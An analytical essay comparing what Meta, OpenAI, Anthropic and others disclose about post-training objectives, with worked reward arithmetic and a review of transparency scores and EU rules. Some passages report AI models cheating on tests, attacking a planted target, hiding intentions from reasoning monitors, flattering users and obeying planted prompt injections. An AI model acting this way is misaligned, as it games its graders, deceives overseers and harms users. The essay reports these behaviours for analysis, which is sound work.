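Touvron and colleagues call safety "inherently a long-tail problem", meaning that the difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases. To test this, they kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed, added up to 100,000 safety examples, and plotted the full distribution of safety scores rather than just the average. As they added safety data, the lowest scores gradually disappeared and the mean helpfulness score held steady. The loss had no risk-sensitive term, so the improvement came from the change in data. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests,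 but it refused a much larger share of harmless questions written to look dangerous.

Most of the settings are public. PPO used a clipping range of 0.2, and $\beta$ was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Whitening gives the reward a known scale, so $\beta$ is easier to interpret than usual. At $\beta=0.01$, a divergence of 100 cancels one standard deviation of reward. The paper does not specify which answers the whitening covered or what share of the prompts was tagged for safety.

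To select checkpoints, the team compared candidates' scores from its latest reward models, then had people evaluate the major versions. It ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

### Llama 3: repeated rounds of DPO

The main change in the next generation was the move from PPO to DPO, according to both *LLMs4All* and Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's paper describes six rounds of post-training on models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, Meta gathered new comparisons, trained a reward model, and used it to choose the best of typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt. It then ran SFT on the chosen answers and other data, followed by DPO.

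Meta had also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, repeats this reason for choosing DPO. Without a PPO stage, Llama 2's threshold rule could no longer be part of the loss.

Meta made two changes to standard DPO. It added the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer, with a coefficient of 0.2:

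$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+0.2\,L_{\text{NLL}},\qquad \beta=0.1 .$$

On its own, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose both answers start at the reference model's log-probability of −100, and training moves the preferred answer to −110 and the rejected one to −130. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer.

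Whether the extra term prevents this depends on how the code computes it. If the term sums over tokens, it rises by $0.2\times10=2$, which outweighs the fall in the DPO loss. If it averages over the 100 tokens, it rises by only 0.02. Meta described the term in words and cited an earlier method that divides by length, so averaging is more likely.

The other change was to leave formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of an answer, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss would raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta found that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

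At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings, so no single training run with the published loss would produce the final weights. The report gives the loss, $\beta$ and the 0.2 coefficient, but it doesn't list the models Meta averaged.

### Llama 4 and Muse Spark: a few sentences each

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 gave a new order of stages: light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta said that too much SFT or DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning. It removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy and kept filtering prompts during reinforcement learning to retain medium and hard ones. The announcement did not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm or give the rewards, the penalty or any coefficient.

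Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4 comparable to Llama 3's. In October 2026, its own researchers were still citing the Llama 4 announcement as their source on the model.

Muse Spark replaced Llama as Meta's leading line a year after that announcement, and its weights were not open at first. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) contains the clearest public statement of Muse Spark's training objective: "our RL training maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time." The simplest reading is average correctness minus a multiple of the answer's length. But the sentence also fits plain mean-centering, GRPO's division by the standard deviation and fine-tuning on correct answers, which all reward correctness but weight easy and hard prompts differently.

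The post reports that on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning in response to the penalty, and later lengthened it again to improve further. Meta also reports that the share of training problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts both grew steadily. Neither result shows how large the penalty was or how Meta rewarded tasks without a correct answer. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists Muse Spark's training data and methods as undisclosed.

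Meta's long public documents on the Muse models are mainly about testing. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents evaluations of catastrophic risks and the evidence behind the decision to launch. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 110 pages, with sections on the model's behavior and performance.

On October 15, 2026, Meta released weights for the series as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 and describes software that others can use to run their own SFT and reinforcement learning on it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that the downloadable model also had extra safety training because outsiders can modify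 open weights. A full account of how Meta trained the original Muse Spark would therefore still omit part of the objective for this version.

### Muse Glimmer's partial recipe

Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on a personal computer, came out in August 2026 with open weights and a brief outline of its training. Verdict, a trade publication, reported that Meta described post-training as SFT combined with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. The technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), followed on October 26.

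The Glimmer team gives the order of post-training as SFT, on-policy distillation from Muse Spark, and then reinforcement learning on several kinds of reward. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra ended with distillation, so "maximizes reward" describes Glimmer's last stage better than theirs. The team says that distilling first consistently improved the results of reinforcement learning, but gives no figures.

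The report describes pretraining much more exactly than post-training. For the first 95% of pretraining, Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's 256 highest-scoring candidates for each token, using a KL loss. The rest used ordinary next-token prediction. For post-training, the report does not specify the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the direction of the KL divergence in distillation, or any coefficients.

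The missing details matter for Glimmer's adjustable reasoning effort. The team split the answers to each prompt into subgroups and gave each subgroup its own length penalty, but the report does not specify whether they compared each answer with its own subgroup or with all the answers to the prompt. Suppose eight answers are all correct and 5,000 tokens long. If the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.02 for the four low-effort answers and 0.002 for the four high-effort ones, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.99. All eight answers have an advantage of zero if they are compared within their subgroups. If they are compared with the mean of all eight, the low-effort answers get −0.045 and the high-effort ones get +0.045.

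Glimmer's safety rewards also bear on the claim about risk. They always included a penalty when the model acted on an instruction planted by an attacker. The team also rewarded finishing the task and recognizing untrusted content. The size of the penalty determines how much caution the reward encourages. Suppose every task contains one attack, and one policy finishes 95% of tasks and obeys 10% of attacks, while another finishes 85% and obeys 2%. If finishing earns 1 point and the penalty for obeying is 1 point, the first policy scores higher, 0.85 to 0.83. If the penalty is 2 points, the second scores higher, 0.81 to 0.75.

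Glimmer's attack success score on the prompt-injection benchmark Siren AgentDojo was 28.4 (lower is better), compared with 25.6 for Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3 for Qwen3.6-27B. The penalty evidently did not stop every attack, although the benchmark's attacks may differ from those in training.

These disclosures are enough to imitate the general approach, but not to repeat the training. The release consists of full-precision and compressed weights and a small model that speeds up generation. NVIDIA's page for Glimmer lists the size and collection of the training data as "Undisclosed". The report also identifies the teacher only as Muse Spark, so outsiders can't tell whether it matches the version that Meta later opened.

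### What disappeared, and what Llama 3 can still support

| Item | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Muse Glimmer (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | PPO objective with settings | DPO with an added term, in words | Order of stages | One sentence | Order of stages |
| Reward source | Two reward models and a rule | Reward model and human comparisons | Missing | Correctness | Kinds of reward listed |
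| Reward and task weights | Safety threshold, but no prompt shares | Data shares by category | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Advantage normalization | Whitened rewards | Does not apply to DPO | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Regularizer | KL penalty with coefficients | $\beta$ and the 0.2 term | Missing | Length penalty without a value | Length penalties without values |
| Prompt selection | Described | Described | Easy prompts removed | Missing | Partly described |
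| Checkpoint selection | Reward scores, then human judges | Averaged models, not listed | Missing | Missing | Repeated safety tests, no rule |

Disclosure of the coefficients stopped with Llama 4 and has not resumed. Glimmer's report restored some of the description of rewards and prompts, but no checklist item is as complete as it was for Llama 2.

Llama 3 is the last Meta flagship with a detailed account of post-training, but that account is weak evidence of what Meta does now. Meta moved reinforcement learning to the center of its recipe with Llama 4, less than a year after the Llama 3 paper. It then presented Muse Spark as the product of a "ground-up overhaul", with a new reinforcement-learning system that it says delivers smooth, predictable gains. Meta chose DPO in 2024 after comparing it with PPO on the models, data and software of the time, so the reason for that choice may no longer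 hold.

Glimmer's report contains newer evidence about its teacher, Muse Spark, though only in passing. To build Glimmer's training data, the team collected high-reward answers from several of Muse Spark's reinforcement-learning and RLHF runs. Meta therefore used human feedback to train some versions of Muse Spark, in addition to the correctness reward described in its announcement. The report does not identify which of those runs, if any, produced the released version.

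## What closed developers say

Meta stopped publishing training coefficients with Llama 4. OpenAI had similarly reduced its disclosures two years earlier. Its InstructGPT paper of March 2022 gave the full reinforcement-learning objective, including the term for pretraining text. In its roughly 100-page GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

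OpenAI disclosed a little about GPT-4's post-training. It named RLHF as the method and described an additional reward in the report's discussion of safety. On certain prompts, a GPT-4 classifier compared each answer with a written rubric and decided whether it was, for example, a refusal in the desired style or harmful content. Training then rewarded or penalized the answer accordingly. Much of what closed developers disclose today also appears in passages about something other than the training recipe.

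### A few words on method

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model it released in September 2026. In the training section, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" and learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. This description is consistent with PPO, GRPO, GSPO or plain mean-centering, and with any reward. The section takes up about one page, while OpenAI devotes nearly 30 pages of the card to how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

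Other passages are slightly more specific. OpenAI writes that its alignment improvements extend to "our grading during reinforcement learning". *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats the phrase without describing the change. In one test, OpenAI planted an easier target next to a very hard hacking problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In the most informative sentence, OpenAI says that it built no training tasks to match this test, but that its training does "penalize cheating and unauthorized actions" when they arise in other tasks.

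The effect of such a penalty depends on its size and on how often the grader notices cheating, and OpenAI gives neither number. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 1% of the time, cheating succeeds 50% of the time, and an undetected success earns 1 point. If the grader catches 80% of cheating attempts, cheating has a higher expected score than honest work unless the penalty exceeds about 0.11 points. If it catches only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 1.95 points.

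OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those models were part of the reward source if they graded answers, but they may have left the objective unchanged if they only monitored the run for misbehavior.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes two cheaper models trained "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra". This wording is loose enough that OpenAI could have used reinforcement learning for Astra and distillation for the two cheaper models, as Alibaba did for its largest and smaller Qwen3 models.

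Anthropic's cards have a similar balance. The executive summary of the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) covers risks, safeguards and test results. It also mentions a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", so Anthropic can vary at least some of the safety training separately from the rest. The separable part could be a training stage, a set of prompts or a term in the reward.

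The training summary in these cards barely changes from one model to the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the newest summary and earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that the model underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behavior aligns with the values in Claude's constitution. This describes a goal that many different losses could serve. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds one fact about method by listing "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning".

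Google and xAI have been more specific about the kinds of reward they use, at least for models they have since replaced. Google's Gemini 2.5 report (2025) describes SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with a focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. xAI's Grok 4 model card (August 2025) lists "human feedback, verifiable rewards, and model grading", along with SFT for specific capabilities.

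The table applies the checklist to these descriptions of training.

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, recent Claude Opus models | Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Reinforcement learning, no algorithm | Reinforcement learning, no algorithm | SFT and reinforcement learning, no algorithm | SFT and reinforcement learning, no algorithm |
| Reward source | Penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions | Preference data | Checkers and generative reward models | Human feedback, checkers and model graders |
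| Reward and task weights | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Advantage normalization | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Regularizer | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Prompt selection | Some attacks from automated red-teaming | Missing | Some kinds of problem named | Missing |
| Checkpoint selection | Alignment tests that can block internal use | Missing | Missing | Missing |

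No column would let a reader decide between $p$, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ and $\log p$ as the quantity that training ascends.

### Training against an attacker

The GPT-6 Astra card has better evidence about worst-case objectives in its section on robustness than in its section on training. To make the model resist prompt injection, OpenAI used adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated agent that searches for attacks. An ideal version of this method would maximize

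$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[R(x,a,y)\big]\Big],$$

where $x$ is a legitimate task and $A$ is the set of attacks that the agent could insert. The objective averages over tasks but takes the worst attack on each one. It applies only if the attacker keeps adapting to the model in training, unlike the fixed attacks that NVIDIA used for one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers. OpenAI's brief description in the card doesn't settle whether GPT-Red adapted.

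OpenAI also uses both kinds of criterion when it tests the model. For indirect prompt injection, it reports the average share of queries on which the model resists the attack, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For multi-turn jailbreaks, it reports what it calls the worst-case success rate, under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts.

The second criterion is much harder to meet. If failures were independent, a model that resists 99.79% of attacks would have a 19% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and a model that resists 96.23% would have a 98% chance. OpenAI does not disclose whether it uses the worst-case rate to choose checkpoints.

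It does say that alignment tests can block a model from internal use. Such a test works as a constraint if a model cannot make up for failing it with a high score elsewhere.

### Statements of intended behavior

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The constitution, which Anthropic rewrote in January 2026, explains the company's reasoning at length and absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create biological weapons.

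A developer can turn the same rule into several training objectives. It could write answers that follow the rule and use them for SFT, have a grader score each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, or give zero to any answer that breaks the rule at all. OpenAI writes that it teaches Astra the Model Spec through "a large and varied set of examples", which could describe any of these.

Cautious language in such a document does not necessarily imply a risk-sensitive objective. According to the constitution, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million would misuse them. Plain averaging can give the same result. If helping an honest user is worth 1 and helping a malicious one is worth −10 million, then with one malicious user in a million the average value of helping is about −9.

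In late 2025, users extracted an earlier version of this text from Claude Opus 4.5, and an Anthropic researcher confirmed that it was based on a real document used in training. It went further than the later version, saying that Claude should prefer cautious actions and accept a worse expected outcome if the variance is lower. This is risk aversion in the strict sense, close to the "mean minus variance" criterion applied earlier to policies A and B.

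Even so, Anthropic could have taught this caution by maximizing the average grade, as in the earlier square-root example. If a grader gives higher marks to the cautious choice, the model becomes risk-averse about outcomes in the world, even though the training is risk-neutral about grades.

### Research papers from the same companies

Papers by closed developers can be as exact as those by open ones, but their connection to a released model is usually unclear, as it is with the GSPO paper and Qwen3.

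Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training in two stages. In the first, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then is trained on the revisions with SFT. In the second, a model judges which of two answers is less harmful, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each comparison. Anthropic combined these judgments with human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, whose score was the reward for reinforcement learning.

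When the judge applies one randomly drawn principle to each comparison, the reward model learns an average of the verdicts across principles. Suppose there are 16 principles, and answer A seriously violates one but is slightly better than answer B on the other 15. The judge picks A in 15 of 16 comparisons on average, and the reward model learns to score A higher by $\ln 15$, or about 2.7. A rule based on the worst violation would pick B.

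Anthropic says that Claude now uses the constitution to write training data and to rank possible responses. Ranking is consistent with the 2022 method, but the current constitution is a long essay rather than a short list of principles. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it still draws one passage at random, or how it handles conflicts between passages.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) develops the GPT-4 classifier into a formula:

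$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the usual reward model's score. Each $\phi_i$ is a language model's estimate of whether a statement about the answer is true, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". OpenAI fitted the weights $w_i$ so that good answers to safety prompts would score higher than bad ones. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

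Because the formula is a sum, a high enough reward model score can outweigh the rules. Llama 2's threshold prevented this for answers with a very low safety score.

*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), also from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about written safety policies. The first stage is SFT on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant policy. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, a second model is given the policy text and scores the answers without seeing the reasoning.

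OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models. In the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that reasoning lets its models "follow specific guidelines and model policies". That sounds like deliberative alignment, but OpenAI doesn't name a method there. OpenAI plausibly still uses some form of deliberative alignment, though the weights and graders have probably changed.

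### gpt-oss: weights without a recipe

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to the model card, OpenAI post-trained them with reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, on problems in coding, mathematics, science and other areas. OpenAI never published a formula for o3's training objective, so readers cannot look it up as they can when DeepSeek refers to an earlier paper.

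Anyone can measure how often gpt-oss solves a problem, but this does not reveal its training objective. A model that solves 90% of problems in every category could have been trained to optimize a plain average over well-chosen data, or with a procedure that kept adding weight to the weakest category. Researchers would need intermediate training checkpoints to tell which, and OpenAI did not release them.

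In OpenAI's paper on the "worst-case frontier risks" of open-weight models, "worst-case" refers to misuse of the model rather than to a training objective. OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve.

### Accounts written after a failure

A developer can hardly explain a fault that originated in training without describing part of the training objective. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In May it disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

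OpenAI's account describes a set of reward signals with relative weights, which suggests that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. For example, if an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9, the honest answer earns more only if ratings have less than 37.5% of the weight. OpenAI did not publish the weights.

OpenAI did reveal how it had chosen the model. Offline tests and a trial with users looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. It said it would treat behavior problems as reasons to block future launches.

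In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality setting. The reward had favored metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that setting, which OpenAI had not intended. This explanation revealed that OpenAI had rewards for particular personalities.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of error in April 2026. During training of Claude Mythos Preview, reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, although Anthropic had meant to keep the reasoning hidden. The actual objective therefore differed from the intended one, and even a complete description of the recipe would have been wrong if written before someone found the bug.

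Not every public failure leads a developer to disclose information about its rewards. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that a code change had added outside the model, so its explanation contained nothing about rewards. Disclosures prompted by failures also overrepresent the reward signals that went wrong, because OpenAI had no comparable reason to describe the signals that worked.

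### Limits on what graders see

Safety commitments sometimes restrict the reward. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, meaning the model's written reasoning, during reinforcement learning. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ the final answer, the reward is then $R(x,a)$, and the policy gradient, with $b$ as the baseline, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,a)-b)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big)\big].$$

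The first gradient shows that training still changes the reasoning by making reasoning that leads to rewarded answers more likely. But two lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer have the same advantage.

Whether the grader can read a model's reasoning matters when the model cheats. Suppose a model tampers with a set of tests and earns 1 point because the grader doesn't notice. If the grader can't read the reasoning, the model earns the point whether or not it wrote down what it was doing. If the grader can read the reasoning and gives zero for admitted tampering, a model that tampers silently earns more than one that is open about it. OpenAI's researchers found this effect in a 2025 experiment, where penalizing suspicious reasoning taught a model to hide its intentions while it kept cheating.

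The commitment rules out one kind of cautious objective, a heavy penalty for any sign of bad intent in the reasoning. It does not cover the rest of the reward. A length penalty requires a program that only counts reasoning tokens, and it is unclear whether such a program qualifies as a grader that sees them.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and OpenAI is still investigating.

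### Reasons for silence, and replies to them

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was the more pressing of the GPT-4 report's two reasons for withholding details, and that safety would become more important later.

The competitive reason for withholding methods is credible. DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024, and NVIDIA and Alibaba have both since used it to train their own models. A company that published a better method could expect competitors to use it too. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold a general description, because a developer could disclose whether it ever gives extra weight to its worst-performing tasks without revealing its coefficients.

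In response to the safety argument for secrecy, Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told The Verge that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. They need to know the rewards for the same reason. Customers who had known about GPT-4o's new rating signal might have checked the model for flattery. Developers have a better case for hiding particular prompts, because an attacker who knew which attacks the training covered could try others. That reason would not justify withholding the form of the loss or the advantage normalization.

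Imitation has become a more prominent concern since then. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors, including DeepSeek, of collecting its models' reasoning on a large scale to train their own. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act against such copying by Chinese companies, which they describe as a threat to national security. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped found, warns that copyists can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

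The risk of copying is a better explanation for hiding reasoning traces than for hiding objectives. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a copied model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs and how much compute the copyist has. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on answers from Qwen3 32B without knowing Alibaba's reward weights. The worry that copied models will lack safety measures is a reason to publish safety training methods, so that people who build on copied capabilities can apply those methods too.

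OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem of adversarial distillation, according to Semafor. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, lists model training as one of the company's defenses, along with safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI therefore probably also trains its models to resist imitation, using a reward or dataset that outsiders can't see.

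Developers could compromise by disclosing details to selected outsiders. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how much to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. An assessor with access to the reward code could check the statement about hidden reasoning, or find out whether GPT-Red adapts during training, without OpenAI publishing the code.

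## What transparency scores and disclosure laws bring out

Embedded assessors see what a developer agrees to show them, and they may not be allowed to share it. Researchers have tried to increase public disclosure by scoring developers on it, and legislators by requiring it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has scored developers since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and methods behind a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use after release.

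### How the index works

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own reports, with an answer for each indicator. The researchers wrote reports for the other six, including Alibaba, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents. Two researchers then scored every answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers. The companies could respond to their first scores, and by the end the average score had risen by almost 10 points.

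Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those written by the researchers. A company can disclose information that nobody could have found by searching, such as how it organizes its staff. Companies willing to write a report may also already be more open. Either way, a company's total score partly measures how much effort it put into the index.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall is hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed. Only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Some indicators also became stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities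 it specifically optimized for.

The set of companies also changed, but seven of the nine scored in both years lost points. Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM gained 31. Participation also fell, which is a sign of decline that does not depend on the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

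The comparison between years is more reliable for training objectives because the indicators on training methods barely changed. About half the companies now disclose their training stages and objectives, fewer than before. Meta lost the points for both with Llama 4, which had no technical report.

### The indicators that concern post-training

Seven indicators bear most directly on post-training. The table gives the scores of six developers whose models appear in earlier sections.

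| Indicator | Alibaba (Qwen3) | DeepSeek (R1) | Meta (Llama 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training stages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not itemized in the paper |
| Objective of each stage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not itemized in the paper |
| Code to train and run the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models it derives from, such as a teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
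| Capabilities optimized in post-training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety measures added in post-training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests of how well those measures work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 100** | **26** | **32** | **31** | **35** | **46** | **41** |

Wan and colleagues do not list all of these scores, but the rest can be worked out from figures they give. Anthropic, for instance, earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and methods. Its 25% score on the 12 indicators about acquiring data accounts for all 3, so it earned nothing for stages or objectives. OpenAI also earned nothing for these, because it scored on only two indicators where Anthropic did not, and neither concerns training. DeepSeek scored wherever Alibaba did, apart from three indicators on versioning and safeguards for customers, so it earned any points that Alibaba did for stages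 and objectives.

The paper gives inconsistent totals for Anthropic and Meta. One passage lists them as 43 and 28, but the figures in the table match the paper's reported changes from 2024.

Of the six developers, only the three with open weights list the capabilities they optimized for. All three closed developers score on safety measures, but DeepSeek is the only open one that does. The closed developers' system cards follow a similar pattern, describing safeguards at length and training briefly. A list of safety measures can show that a developer trained a model to refuse certain requests, but not how much helpfulness the developer was willing to give up for this.

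For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answers that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive position. Google gives more specific reasons, such as the risk that details of its training data would help someone poison that data, but this reason does not apply to the form of a loss function.

### What a point for objectives is worth

A company can earn the point for objectives without publishing a loss. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* includes the scoring rule, which requires a company to characterize the update made at each stage by giving the stage's intent (such as making the model less harmful), the loss it minimizes, or test results from before and after. The indicator's example answer describes RLHF as aligning outputs with human preferences and the last stage as reducing harmful responses. That answer would earn the point,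 but it is compatible with PPO, DPO or SFT on filtered answers, and with any balance between helpfulness and safety.

Alibaba earned its point because the researchers credited it with naming five training stages by their objective, three in pretraining and two in post-training. The passage they quote for post-training describes two aims: control over how long the model thinks and distillation into smaller models. Qwen's technical report gives no formula, reward weights or KL coefficient, so the point reflects much less disclosure than a reader might assume.

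The indicator for code has a similar limit, because the code a company releases does not have to match what it used internally. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to score on this indicator.

Total scores are an even poorer guide to what a company discloses about its training objectives. DeepSeek scored 32, below Anthropic's 46 and OpenAI's 35, even though it published R1's reward rules and GRPO formula, and later the clipping range and KL coefficient. It got zeros for usage data, the model's impact, monitoring after release and safeguards for customers. Anthropic did well in those areas but published neither the stages nor the objectives of Claude 4.

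The index also has no indicator for how a developer weights tasks, whether it gives extra attention to those with the worst results, or how it chooses a checkpoint. These omissions are reasonable in an index that also has to cover water use, labor conditions and government contracts. But a company could score 100 without disclosing whether it maximizes average reward, so the scores can't be used as evidence for or against the claim.

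### What the EU requires, and who may see it

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to disclose the objective. Since August 2, 2025, its rules have applied to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. For models already on the market then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Annex XI of the Act requires a developer's technical documentation to describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The documentation must also cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also describe adversarial testing and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where these apply. These requirements overlap with several checklist items, including the loss, the reward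 source and prompt selection.

The wording allows answers that vary widely in precision. A developer could write that it designed its model to give helpful, honest and safe answers, or it could supply the loss with every coefficient. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation, on which developers describe the main training steps in general terms. A regulator with a completed form might still not know whether the developer divided the advantage by the standard deviation.

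The public has no right to see this documentation. Developers must provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities. Those bodies must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which covers matters such as its intended tasks, technical integration and training data, but not what the model is designed to optimize for.

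If the AI Office needs more than the form provides, it can ask a developer for more information and evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. An official with that access could check whether a reward has a threshold like Llama 2's, or whether the weights shift towards the worst tasks during training. These powers do not require the Office to publish what it learns.

### Open models and the public data summary

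Developers of some open models are exempt even from providing documentation to regulators. The exemption applies if the developer uses a free and open-source license and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training objective, so it could release a model under such a license without describing the objective to anyone. Ai2 chose to publish the loss, data and code for Olmo 3, though the exemption would have allowed it to publish far less.

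The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developers of the largest open models must therefore document their objectives, but only authorities have a right to read that documentation, as with closed models.

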